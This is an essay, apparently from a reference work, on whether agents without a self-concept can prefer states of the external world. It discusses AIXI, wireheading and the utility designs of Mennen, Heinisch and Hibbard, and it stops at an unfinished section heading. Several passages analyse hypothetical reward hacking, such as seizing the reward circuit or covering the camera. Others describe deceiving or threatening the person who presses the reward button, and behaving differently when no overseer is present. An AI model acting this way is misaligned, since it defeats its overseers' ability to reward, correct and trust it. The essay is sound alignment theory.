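# Can an agent with no concept of itself have preferences about the external world?

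## What the question asks

In decision theory and AI theory, an agent is a system that takes in information and chooses what to do. People and chess programs are agents in this sense, as are thermostats on a generous reading. Theorists usually credit an agent with preferences, meaning that it ranks some outcomes above others and acts to bring about the ones it ranks higher. Some theoretical agents represent only the signals they receive and send. Others represent a whole world but leave themselves out of it. The question is whether agents like these can want something to be true of the physical world, such as that a certain lamp be lit, and what, if anything, they would have to represent about themselves in order to want it.

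### Actions, inputs and outcomes

In the standard picture, an agent interacts with its surroundings in a loop. At each step the agent acts, its surroundings change, and its sensors deliver an *input* (many authors write "observation" or "percept"). The agent's *history* is the sequence of actions and inputs so far. After three steps with actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, the history is a₁x₁a₂x₂a₃x₃, and an agent with a perfect memory can base its fourth action on all of it.

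*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the loop with a man called Alexei who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He may be unsure which game he is playing and experiment to find out, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". They are also commonly called *Cartesian*, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. A Cartesian agent's model places it outside the world, with an input channel and an output channel as the only links. Another character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and her choices are facts about it. Any agent that someone builds will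 be in Emmy's position, though much of the theory describes agents like Alexei.

An *external state* is a fact about the world outside the agent's input channel, whether or not any input reveals it. The number of coins in a sealed box is an external state. Different external states can produce the same input. For example, a webcam facing a closed door sends the same picture whether the room behind it is empty or full.

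A *utility function* gives a number to each possible outcome. A ranking shows which outcomes the agent likes better, but not by how much, which matters when the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to. According to expected utility theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an agent ought to maximise expected value, which is calculated from its utility function and a probability function. Suppose an agent gives 10 to a dry picnic, 6 to an afternoon at home and 0 to a wet picnic. If the chance of rain is one half, going out is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent stays at home. If it had given 4 to the afternoon at home, it would have gone out, even though its ranking of the three outcomes would have been the same.

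### What a utility function can range over

This definition doesn't specify what the numbers are assigned to. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes the candidates by drawing a boundary between agent and environment. External states are on one side, the agent's internal states are on the other, and inputs and actions cross between them. Four maps, applied in order, make up one step of the loop between agent and environment. *Observe* takes external states to inputs, as a video camera does. *Orient* takes inputs to internal states, as when raw pixels turn into the memory of a face. *Decide* takes internal states to actions, and *execute* takes an action and the current external state to the next external state.

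A utility function can take any of the four kinds of thing as its argument. The essay's example of an agent that values external states is a paperclip maximiser that sees the universe only through a 1080 × 1920 monitor and acts on it only with a keyboard and mouse. Its utility is the number of paperclips in the universe, whatever the screen shows. A game-playing program that values the sight of a high score has a utility function over inputs, and so does a person who would gladly move into a perfect virtual reality. "Meditation bot" values its own inner peace, which is an internal state. "Twitch-bot", which has no sensors or memory and can only twitch or not twitch, values an action, assigning a utility of 1 to twitching. A utility function can also combine these kinds. For example, a utilitarian who also refuses on principle to do certain things has a utility function over both external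 states and actions.

So the question is which agents can have a utility function over external states. Such a function is easy to write down, but an agent receives only inputs, never the external states themselves, so it must evaluate something that stands in for them. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its interactions and then compute utility from that model. An agent's *world model* is whatever in it represents external states and how actions change them. A *latent variable* is a quantity in the model that the agent never observes directly and has to infer from inputs. For the paperclip maximiser, the stock of a warehouse with no camera in it would be a latent variable.

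### No world, or no self

The phrase "an agent with no concept of itself" can suggest two kinds of agent. One represents only its inputs and outputs, and so has no representation of a world. The other represents a world in detail but doesn't represent itself. Alexei could easily be the second kind. He could know every room of the game, including the ones off the screen, without taking any figure in it to be himself.

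Valuing only inputs is different from both shortfalls. A program with an excellent model of its game may still value only the score on the screen. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue about an idealised agent that maximises expected reward, calls this kind of indifference to the world "preference solipsism". The term describes what an agent values, and we can't infer from that what the agent is able to represent.

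An agent may represent only a world, only itself, both, or neither. There is little direct dispute about three of these four cases.

An agent that represents both itself and the external world, as an ordinary adult does, can have preferences about the world if anything can. People disagree only about how much of its self-representation contributes to those preferences.

An agent that represents neither itself nor the external world can rank only patterns of input and output. It is hard to argue that such an agent represents a state of the world, such as a lit lamp, as its goal. People can dispute which agents are like this, because a program that predicts its inputs well may have to contain something that functions as a model of whatever produces them.

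An agent that represents itself but not the world is the odd case. Such an agent is impossible if representing itself means representing itself as one physical thing among others, because it would have to represent those others too. A weaker version is possible, such as a program that can inspect its own code and knows nothing else. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender of AIXI describes a related case, in which a scanner reads the machine's transistors and prints a 0 or a 1 for each on its input tape, so that the machine receives facts about itself as further input. Her opponent replies that an agent could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still not grasp that its own future choices depend on those transistors. That is a good point about self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that an agent needs self-knowledge to have preferences about the external world.

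The dispute is about whether an agent that represents a world but not itself can have preferences about that world. Some think it can, because a world model is all it needs. Others think such an agent isn't really possible, because an agent must represent its own place in a world to represent that world as objective. A third view is that the agent must be able to refer to the program it runs, but need not represent a body or a location. Finally, those who think Cartesian agents can have preferences only about their inputs will deny that a world model helps unless it includes the agent.

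### Forms of self-representation

How plausible these views are depends on how much "representing itself" requires. At one extreme, an agent such as Twitch-bot has no self-representation at all.

A *sensor model* requires slightly more. It represents how external states, including the condition of the sensors, produce the inputs. An agent with a sensor model can work out that a black picture may mean a dark room or a lens cap. This is self-representation only in a weak sense, because the model includes the camera but need not represent it as part of any agent.

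A *self-model* with *self-location* comes next. A self-model represents the agent as one physical thing among the others in its world model, and self-location represents where in that world the agent is. An agent could have a self-model without self-location, just as a traveller could read a plan of a railway station that shows every traveller as a dot and not know which dot she is. A delivery robot with both can foresee that it will not fit through a certain door, or that a flat battery will strand it halfway down the corridor.

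*Own-program reference* is the ability to refer to the program one runs and to reason about what that program outputs. The program is represented as an abstract procedure, which might be running in one place, in several or in none. In an informal version, given in a comment in the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the agent asks itself, "suppose I (my decision algorithm) were to output X", and works out what would follow in the universes it cares about. A program can refer to itself without paradox. Demski and Garrabrant give a short program for an agent and another for its universe, and let each refer to the other by quining, a programming technique that gives a program access to its own source text. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* allows for something similar. Its basic world model contains three of the framework's four maps and leaves out *decide*. Adding the agent's own *decide*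 map gives what the essay calls a "Cartesian World Model plus Self".

A *first-person concept* is, on the usual view, the most demanding of all. It is the concept a thinker expresses with "I" and uses to think of itself as itself. Even for the robot in bay 4, believing that the robot in bay 4 has a flat battery is different from believing "I have a flat battery".

The forms are listed in this order for convenience, and an agent might well have a later one without an earlier one. A program that analyses its own source text may not represent the computer it runs on. Small children say "I" years before they understand how eyes work, and no adult can write out the program that he or she runs, if people run programs at all. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes an agent whose record of the past includes the values it has computed, so the model it learns includes an algorithm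 for computing them. Such an agent represents its own valuing but need not know where it is.

### What it takes to have a preference

The other unclear word is "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", and notes that most philosophers take X and Y to be propositions, which can be true or false. The proposition "the lamp is lit" is about a lamp and doesn't mention any agent, which is much of the reason an agent might seem able to prefer that it be true without representing itself. There are several accounts of what having such a preference requires, and they differ greatly.

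On the least demanding account, a preference is a disposition to choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. Philosophers have a similar account of desire. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* starts from the formula "To desire X is to be disposed to bring about X", but rejects it as too simple because a desire brings nothing about without other mental states. It then adopts Robert Stalnaker's version, which says that someone who desires something is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if his or her beliefs were true. Because this version refers to beliefs, it brings representation back into the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection, from Dennis Stampe among others, that accounts of this kind, including the refined version, count too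 many things as desires. The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks that preferences in economics are dispositions that depend on beliefs in this way, and that quite different underlying mechanisms can realise them.

On another definition, an agent has a preference when it chooses as if it were maximising some utility function. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, devised the formal tools for this. The function's numbers are constructed to fit the preference ordering, and the agent need not contain them anywhere. But utility functions over different things can fit the same behaviour, so the behaviour may not show whether a preference is about the external world. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* imagines Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation of it. Because everything Alice learns reaches her as input, a utility function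 over inputs can yield exactly her choices, provided it gives a terrible score to the input of entering the simulation. This description is more complicated than one in terms of the world, and the essay recommends the simpler one. That helps with Alice but not with a thermostat, for which descriptions in terms of inputs and of internal states are equally simple.

The most demanding account of preference requires a state inside the agent that represents the preferred object and guides action accordingly. Dietrich and List (2016) defend a view of this kind in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They argue that preferences are no less real than electrons and don't merely re-describe behaviour. In their example, Franz leaves his office for a café because he wants coffee and believes that the café has coffee and his office has none. The same standard can be applied outside economics.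 By this standard, finding out whether an agent wants the lamp lit requires looking inside the agent for something that represents the lamp.

The answer may therefore depend on which account of preference is meant. A thermostat is disposed to keep a room near 20 degrees and has no concept of the room or of itself. If a disposition is enough for a preference, then agents with no concept of themselves can have preferences about the external world, and the thermostat is one of them. It has no preference if a preference must represent its object. Even on the first account, the "yes" is a little doubtful because, as *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out, the thermostat responds only to the temperature in a tiny region around its sensor. A candle under the sensor would make it switch off the heating in a freezing room.

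### The lamp and the photograph

A small example illustrates these distinctions. A lamp is off, and a camera facing it sends the agent one of two inputs, *bright* or *dark*. If nothing covers the lens, the input is *bright* when the lamp is on and *dark* when it is off. The agent takes one of two actions. It can press a switch, which lights the lamp with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing, or it can put a bright photograph over the camera, which then always sends *bright* while the lamp stays off. After acting, the agent receives one input and the interaction ends.

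The external state consists of whether the lamp is on or off and whether the lens is clear or covered. An unlit lamp in front of a clear lens produces the input *dark*, and the other three possible states produce *bright*. An agent that represents how the input depends on the external state has a sensor model.

One utility function gives 1 to the input *bright* and 0 to *dark*. Another gives 1 to a lit lamp and 0 to an unlit one, whatever input the camera provides. The room and the two actions are the same for every agent, but agents can differ in which of these functions they have and how much they represent. An agent might represent only the two inputs, the inputs along with the lamp and the camera, or all of these and the machine that is about to press the switch.

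## The view that such an agent can want only inputs

Suppose the agent in the lamp example has learned the odds and receives a number with each input, 1 with *bright* and 0 with *dark*. The agent wants this number to be as high as possible. Pressing the switch gives an expected number of 0.9 and covering the lens with the photograph gives 1, so the agent covers the lens. The lamp stays off, but this isn't a failure by the agent's own standard, which depends only on the number.

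On one view, every Cartesian agent is in roughly this position, because its model places it outside the world and so it can want only inputs. Most of the case for this view comes from posts that Rob Bensinger wrote in 2013 and 2014 on "naturalized induction", his term for a way of learning suited to agents that are physically part of the world they learn about. Bensinger drew on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a character called Rob speaks for both men, and an invented opponent called Xia defends AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent.

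### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and favours short ones. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Each input x consists of an observation, such as a camera picture, and a numerical reward r. Hutter imagines a person who presses a button to send high rewards when AIXI does well.

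At step k, AIXI looks ahead to some final step m, its horizon, and picks its action by this rule:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W

where W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), for all programs q such that U(q, a₁…aₘ) = x₁…xₘ

U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about everything outside the agent. It takes the agent's actions and prints inputs in response. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves its weight. W adds up the weights of all the programs that would print the inputs x₁…xₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ. A program that would have printed different inputs contributes nothing, which is how AIXI learns from experience.

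The rest of the rule is planning. Σ(x) adds up the total reward from now until the horizon, rₖ + … + rₘ, over every input that might come next, and max(a) picks the best action at that point. The two alternate because AIXI can choose its actions but not its inputs.

Bensinger describes a simple version of this kind of agent, in which each action and input is either 0 or 1. The agent considers four hypotheses: the environment always returns 0, always returns 1, copies the agent's action or reverses it. It starts by giving each a probability of 25 per cent. When it outputs 1 and receives 1, only "always 1" and "copy" remain, at 50 per cent each. If the agent prefers to receive 1s, it will always output 1 from then on, since both hypotheses predict a 1 in return. It will never learn which of the two is true, and its preferences give it no reason to find out.

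No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including ones that never finish. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each at most t steps per turn. It would still need about t × 2^l steps per turn, or more than 10^300 for 1,000-bit programs. Bensinger thinks AIXI would go wrong even on a computer with unlimited power, though he accepts that Solomonoff induction never predicts worse than any computable method by more than a fixed amount.

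### Where the argument bites

The rewards are the only part of the rule that represents value, and AIXI reads them from its input. One of its programs might simulate a whole city with street lamps, but AIXI uses only the program's output. The city is a latent variable that helps to predict inputs, and whether its lamps are lit doesn't affect the total reward unless it changes one of the rewards.

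The rule also doesn't describe the input channel as a physical thing. It equates what the program prints with what AIXI senses, and AIXI can doubt which program is correct but not this link. Bensinger calls the link a "bridge axiom" and wants to replace it with bridge hypotheses, which would relate the agent's experiences to parts of a physical world and which the agent could revise. An agent with bridge hypotheses could suspect that its vision depends on a particular chip, and so predict that it will see nothing if the chip melts.

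Bensinger wants to keep the distinction between data and hypotheses. He illustrates the opposite error, treating different kinds of thing as alike, with TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976. In one of its stories, an ant falls into a river and his friend, a bird, rescues him. The program treated falling as being moved by a character called gravity, so it put gravity in the river too. Gravity drowned because it couldn't swim and had no friends to rescue it. Bensinger thinks an agent should know that experiences and rivers are different kinds of thing, but should also be able to work out how its experiences depend on physical things.

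In *The Problem with AIXI*, he writes, "To optimize a universe, you need to think like a native inhabitant of one." He expects bridge hypotheses to improve an agent's beliefs and also to let it want things to be true of the physical universe.

### Three symptoms

Bensinger lists "immortalism" as one of three ways in which AIXI's Cartesian outlook would show itself. AIXI's hypotheses are about which inputs come next, so it has no ordinary way to represent there being no next input. If it is asked to predict what follows its own destruction, it will weigh various things it might see.

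Another symptom is preference solipsism. Even if AIXItl had only an outward-facing camera, it could discover its own hardware from its shadow, a mirror, or specifications in a filing cabinet. Eventually it would find the circuit that registers rewards. The state of this circuit predicts its rewards at least as well as anything its programmers do, and if AIXItl ever tests one against the other, it will find that the circuit is the better predictor. Tampering with the circuit is then a more reliable source of reward than any work in the outside world. Bensinger distinguishes this from drug addiction, to which it is often compared, because an addict may lose sight of goals that he or she still has, whereas AIXItl has no goal other than reward.

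The remaining symptom is a lack of self-improvement. AIXI might learn all about the computer that runs it and still not treat its own thinking as dependent on that computer. It would therefore have trouble seeing why a faster processor would help it think, or why a dead battery would stop it from thinking.

### The anvil

The best-known illustration of immortalism is what Yudkowsky calls the anvil problem. In it, someone builds AIXI and rewards it for scientific discoveries. AIXI is a better scientist than any human, so its owners let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

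AIXI could do this even if it accurately predicted the anvil's path and the damage to the casing. Its mistake would be about what it will experience afterwards. Rob suggests that if AIXI has always operated in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that grit on the lens blurs its view, it may expect to see better once the camera is gone.

Xia's proposed fix is to train AIXI to avoid danger. Its owners could lower its reward a little as it begins to lift the anvil, and raise the reward when it moves away from the edge of a volcano. AIXI would only need to expect low rewards from whatever leads to death, without understanding death itself. Xia adds that AIXI is extremely good at generalising, so after being punished for getting close to eight deadly things, it should recognise a ninth.

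Rob replies that AIXI would be learning what its trainers consider deadly. If it meets a danger too unusual for them to notice, it will correctly predict that no one will press the punishment button, and will carry on. Mild punishments near a cliff also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and an agent that values information might jump to find out. The trainers could increase the punishments until AIXI feared the cliff as much as they want it to fear death, but fear of that one punishment might then dominate everything it did. AIXI would also notice that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment. With nobody in the room, it would have good reason to test whether approaching the cliff still brought punishment, and would find that it didn't.

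The last of these replies is the most damaging, because it depends on AIXI predicting well. The training works only while AIXI has a false belief about why it is punished, and a good predictor will correct false beliefs that it can test.

Some of the danger doesn't depend on whether the agent has a concept of itself, though. V_V, a commenter on the posts, pointed out that any agent that learns by trial and error is at risk where some errors are irreversible. Another commenter, Cyan, added that children would drop the anvil too if their parents didn't watch them. Bensinger agreed that agents need data as well as a sound way of learning from it. But he thinks a newborn would drop the anvil because it hasn't yet seen anyone come to harm, whereas AIXI could watch any number of machines being crushed and still not apply the lesson to itself, because its initial assumptions prevent it. People can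 learn that they will die by seeing others die, because they take themselves to be the same sort of thing.

### Whether AIXI can expect its inputs to end

Xia also suggests adding programs that halt to AIXI's hypotheses, so that it can predict an end to its inputs. Rob answers that a program with a halt instruction is longer than the same program without one, and AIXI has never seen a halt that would favour the longer program. Expecting the inputs to end would be like seeing the numbers 6, 4, 2 and predicting that the word "pineapple" comes next.

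This answer is weaker than it looks. In a much later comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Cole Wyeth noted that the standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs run forever without printing anything more. He added that the probability of this tends to zero in the long run, but that it could be the most plausible hypothesis in particular cases. If so, AIXI's hypotheses already include the end of all input, and the remaining question is how much weight AIXI gives it.

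AIXI may not need to predict an end at all. Consider a program that simulates the laboratory and prints the voltages on the camera's cable and the reward wire. When the simulated anvil lands, both wires go dead and the program prints zeros from then on. The program needs no extra instructions to print those zeros, but it would need them to print a clear view of the laboratory from a camera that no longer exists. Cyan made essentially this point, arguing that a program that predicts something unphysical after the crash has to make an exception for one piece of the universe, which makes the program longer. The commenter itaibn0 objected that every program AIXI gives significant weight must already single out that piece to find the inputs there. That is true, but a program can specify which wire to read without exempting the wire from physics.

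Rob claims that for every program with a realistic view of the agent, there are simpler ones that match it up to the present and then make wrong predictions. He gives no proof, and the laboratory program suggests the claim isn't true in general. If AIXI had learned a program like that one, it would expect a long run of zero rewards after the crash and leave the anvil alone.

### Whether a good learner would acquire a self-model

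The laboratory program is one instance of a broader objection, which Xia raises early in the dialogue. Xia argues that AIXI doesn't lack self-models, because it can include them in its model of the environment. If the simplest explanation of its inputs includes its own hardware, AIXI will come to believe that the hardware exists. V_V makes the same case for intelligent agents generally, and observes that people start out as intuitive dualists and still learn that drugs and head injuries affect the mind.

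Hutter apparently agrees. Wyeth discussed the anvil problem with him and reports that he thinks it won't matter in practice, because the agent will see its own actions through its camera, just as someone writing on paper can see the hand that holds the pen. AIXI would then form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

Bensinger replies that AIXI "can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". Indexical hypotheses are about self-location. AIXI can believe that there is a certain computer in bay 4, but it has no hypothesis that amounts to "I am that computer". There is also a technical obstacle, which is that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so no program on its list contains a complete AIXI. AIXItl is computable but has a similar problem, because it is longer than the programs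 it considers.

Each later max in AIXI's decision rule assumes that AIXI will still choose the best action when the time comes. A magnet that scrambled its memory or a fault that made it choose badly would make that assumption false, but AIXI plans as though neither could happen. V_V offers a way around this. Some of AIXI's programs ignore all its actions after a certain point and hand control to a subroutine inside the simulated world. What happens next then depends on the condition of the simulated machine, so AIXI could see that damaging the machine now would reduce its rewards later. However, the subroutine could only be a computable approximation of AIXI, and AIXI would still need some reason to give such programs a high weight.

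Another commenter, dankane, asked what AIXI would do if it discovered a large computer whose outputs always matched its own. It might make a trivial change to the computer, see that the outputs no longer match, and conclude that its actions affect the world only through this machine. Bensinger found this reasonable but thought AIXI would treat the machine as a useful tool, like a shovel, and take more risks with it than with something it considered itself. Dankane answered that the prospect of losing all influence over its inputs would give AIXI reason enough to be careful.

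I wouldn't call the matter settled in either side's favor, because it depends on program lengths that nobody in the exchange calculates.

Bensinger says his criticism of AIXI is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. Whether it does has little bearing on what AIXI wants, though. Even if AIXI learned everything about its own hardware, it would still try to maximize the sum of its rewards, so it would still put the photograph over the lens.

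### Yudkowsky's gliders

A programmer can replace the reward in AIXI's rule with any other function of its inputs, such as the number of green pixels in the camera picture. But Yudkowsky argues that the programmer can't make AIXI maximise a quality of the external universe.

Yudkowsky turned this into a challenge set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that recreates itself one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Yudkowsky asked how to specify an agent that lives in such a world and acts as if it wants gliders to exist, rather than inputs that look like gliders. The agent may have unlimited computing power, but its designer must not decide in advance which kinds of thing its model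 of the world treats as basic (its ontology). He described the problem as unsolved.

The restriction on ontology makes this hard. If every hypothesis contained a labelled grid, the designer could write a utility function that counts the gliders on it. But AIXI's hypotheses are whatever programs print the right inputs. One might store the grid cell by cell, another might list the coordinates of the live cells, and a third might track gliders as moving objects and have no cells at all. A rule that counts gliders in one program may count none in another. Designers of agents for the real world face the same difficulty, because physicists have changed their minds about what matter consists of and may do so again.

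Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the same toy world. *Finding gliders in the game of life* starts with a model of a Game of Life world with sensors in it, and the task is to locate the gliders within the model. ARC proposes to do this by searching for the reason certain outputs of the model are correlated.

Yudkowsky's challenge shows that a preference about the external world is harder to specify than one about inputs, but not that the agent needs a concept of itself. With a self-model, the agent could work out which patch of the grid it occupies, but it would still need a way to identify gliders elsewhere.

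### The premise that would cover every Cartesian agent

AIXI takes its utility from a reward channel and has no built-in representation of itself as a physical thing. An agent could have either feature without the other, so changing one at a time shows what effect each has.

Suppose AIXI gains a perfect self-model but keeps its reward channel. It will now protect its hardware and improve it sensibly, but it will still want only reward and will probably be better at seizing the reward button. Now suppose instead that AIXI still has no self-model, but its utility function counts lit lamps in its model of the world. It may still let an anvil fall on its hardware, but it no longer has any reason to prefer showing its camera a photograph of lit lamps to switching the lamps on, unless, as Bensinger fears, it mistakes a change to its camera for a change to the world. Preference solipsism therefore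 comes from the reward channel, while immortalism and the lack of self-improvement come from the missing self-model. Bensinger himself notes that some Cartesian agents would not seize their reward channels and that some non-Cartesian agents would.

Extending the argument from AIXI to every Cartesian agent requires also assuming that an agent can have preferences only about what its hypotheses describe, and that a Cartesian agent's hypotheses describe only its inputs. Bensinger comes close to saying this in a reply to Cyan under *The Problem with AIXI*. He writes that a Cartesian agent's hypotheses are all about the agent's internal states and their possible causes, so it can't directly represent a world that doesn't contain it.

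Cyan replies that this view confuses a hypothesis with its predictions. AIXI predicts only inputs, but the hypotheses behind those predictions are programs that can model an entire universe, including states of it in which the agent doesn't exist. Similarly, an astronomer's theory is about stars even though the evidence for it consists of telescope readings. Cyan, a statistician, compares the distinction to the difference between a probability distribution over possible explanations and one over the next piece of data.

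The comparison only partly helps Cyan. Astronomers know which part of the theory stands for a star, but nothing in AIXI's rule marks any part of a program as standing for a lamp. This is Yudkowsky's ontology problem again, though, and an agent with a complete self-model would face it too. Another commenter, matheist, asked how a utility function could correspond to the world when the agent has immediate access only to its perceptions. People have the same limited access and still seem to want things besides perceptions, so limited access can't be enough to establish the premise.

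Bensinger's considered position is also weaker than the premise. He says in *The Problem with AIXI* that an agent whose native thoughts are all Cartesian can't "easily" have preferences over a natural universe, and he grants elsewhere that someone could build a Cartesian agent that wants paperclips and not just the experience of them.

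## The view that a world model is enough

Bensinger made that concession in a discussion under one of his posts. He had written that a Cartesian AI wouldn't care about any values its programmers tried to give it, except ones that amount to patterns of sensory experience. A reader accepted this for AIXI but not for every Cartesian agent. The reader thought an agent could try to make as many paperclips as possible, according to its model of the world, if it updated that model from its inputs and used it to predict the effects of its outputs.

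Bensinger called this a good point. A Cartesian agent could have preferences over its own memory, its own actions, or the inner workings of its environment, which it models as a program. But he was unsure how much progress an agent that wants paperclips would represent. Because the agent thinks of itself as outside the world, it might tamper with its camera and believe that editing the picture was a godlike way of creating paperclips.

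That would be a mistake about cameras, and a sensor model is enough to prevent it. The agent doesn't also need to represent the machine that holds the photograph.

Another reader answered Bensinger's correspondent with an example. Alex Mennen had already designed a Cartesian agent with preferences over its environment.

### Utility over whole histories

Mennen built on Anja Heinisch's proposal to remove the reward from AIXI's input. She expected a clever enough AIXI to threaten or deceive whoever presses the reward button, or to replace them with someone more compliant. Heinisch replaced the sum of rewards in AIXI's decision rule with a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and inputs. Ordinary AIXI is a special case in which the function adds up the rewards in the history.

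She admitted that this makes the designer's job harder, because the designer must describe the good histories in advance instead of rewarding good behaviour as it happens. One of her readers saw a further difficulty, since the machine still has only sensory data to tell real success from apparent success.

Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) makes the same criticism. Heinisch's function depends on what the agent sees, regardless of what is happening outside. It also depends on the agent's actions, so a designer could give a low score to any history in which the agent covers the lens. But the agent would exploit any gap in the list of forbidden actions, perhaps by shining a torch into the camera. Heinisch herself later joked that if designers give high numbers to the histories they associate with saving a damsel in distress, their agent is much more likely to save a princess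 by playing Super Mario.

### Mennen's change to the rule

Mennen's starting point is that two things determine everything that happens, namely the program the world runs on and the agent's actions. A utility function should therefore take a program and a sequence of actions as its arguments. AIXI's rule does contain programs, but it adds up their weights before it multiplies by the rewards, so no single program is available for a utility function to examine. Mennen first moves the rewards inside the sum over programs, which makes no difference to what AIXI does:

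aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) Σ(q) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each program q that fits the actions and inputs now has its own term, and Mennen can replace the rewards with a utility function u:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) Σ(q) u(q, a₁…aₘ) × 2^(−ℓ(q))

To find u(q, a₁…aₘ), one runs the program q on those actions and examines everything that happens inside it, including things it never prints. In a later exchange with Heinisch, Mennen gave the example of an agent that cares whether the program writes zeros to part of its memory that the agent can't see. Inputs have no value in themselves, but they still matter because they rule out programs that would have printed something else, and because the agent can adapt its later actions to them.

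In the lamp example, each program is deterministic, so the switch's 0.9 chance of working becomes a split in weight between programs that simulate a working switch and programs that simulate a broken one.

| Action | Switch works (weight 0.9) | Switch is broken (weight 0.1) | Expected reward | Expected utility if u is 1 for a lit lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the switch | lamp on, input *bright* | lamp off, input *dark* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
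| Cover the lens | lamp off, input *bright* | lamp off, input *bright* | 1 | 0 |

AIXI covers the lens, while Mennen's agent presses the switch. The two agents have the same hypotheses and the same weights, and neither has a self-model. They differ only in that AIXI's decision rule assigns value to the agent's percepts, while the rule for Mennen's agent assigns value to what happens in the environment.

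Mennen concludes that there is "no danger of the agent wireheading", which means tampering with its own inputs to satisfy itself. That is right if u identifies the lamp correctly in each program and the programs with high weight describe the real lamp well. The agent maximises the average amount of light that u measures across its hypotheses, and this increases the light from the real lamp only as far as those hypotheses are accurate. People also depend on accurate beliefs to get what they want, as when someone posts a cheque to a charity without knowing that it has closed.

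### From programs back to histories

Heinisch replied with a proof that her kind of utility function and Mennen's have equal expressive power. A function over histories is already a function over programs and histories that ignores the program. To convert Mennen's kind into hers, one assigns each history the weighted average of the utilities of the programs that fit it. In the lamp example, pressing the switch and seeing *bright* gets 1, pressing it and seeing *dark* gets 0, and covering the lens and seeing *bright* gets 0. An agent that maximises these numbers behaves exactly like Mennen's agent.

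Because the averages depend on the agent's beliefs, the conversion mixes what the agent wants with what it believes, which Mennen's version keeps separate. Another agent might want the lamp lit just as much but think that covering the lens often jolts a loose wire and turns the lamp on. Its function over histories would have to give covering the lens a higher number. Mennen's u would stay the same, since only the weights of the programs would differ.

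Heinisch also noticed that the average involves dividing by a total weight that no program can compute exactly. So even if a program could approach Mennen's utilities steadily from below, it might be able to approximate the converted function only with errors in both directions. She tentatively recommended Mennen's version for this reason.

She also argued that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't choose to build a device that falsifies its own inputs. This result depends heavily on the utility function being well-specified, because her proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which an action would amount to self-deception and have set the utilities accordingly.

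### Utility from a learned model

Bill Hibbard had proposed a more practical relative of this idea in 2011, in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Mennen's agent evaluates every program that fits its history, whereas Hibbard's settles on one. It chooses the model q₀ that best explains the history h, which is the q with the highest value of

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the inputs in h, given the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. The models can involve chance, so even the chosen one may leave several possibilities open about what has happened out of sight. Writing z for a possible sequence of the model's internal states, Hibbard defines the utility of a history as

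u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to an unseen lamp being lit, and a lit lamp is worth 1, the history is worth 0.8. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them while he is writing, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he considers them reasonably happy.

The agent learns its model after the designer has finished work, so the designer can't name a variable in it. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification and have a procedure search the learned model for something that fits. For example, a utility function might give 1 "when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent would then have to find John Smith in its model, perhaps from his address and some photographs, and find whatever corresponds to his health. If nothing fits, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case something fits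 later. During an initial training period, a separate utility function drives the agent to learn the model.

How much the designer must know in advance depends on the environment. A programmer can write a complete model of chess and define utility on it directly. For the physical world, the programmer knows enough to write specifications but not a complete model. Hibbard accepts that his method can't work for someone who knows nothing about the environment, but he thinks utility functions over inputs have the same problem, since such a designer couldn't tell which inputs are good either. Even a designer who relies on a reward channel assumes something substantial about the environment, that the rewards it supplies will accurately reflect how well the agent is doing.

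This reply weakens any argument that only preferences about the world need assumptions from the designer, since preferences about inputs need them too. But Hibbard does not prove that his method works in general. He works through two small examples in which the agent has no reason to falsify its inputs, and he leaves the matching procedure to research on recognising people and objects.

### What Wyeth and Hutter prove

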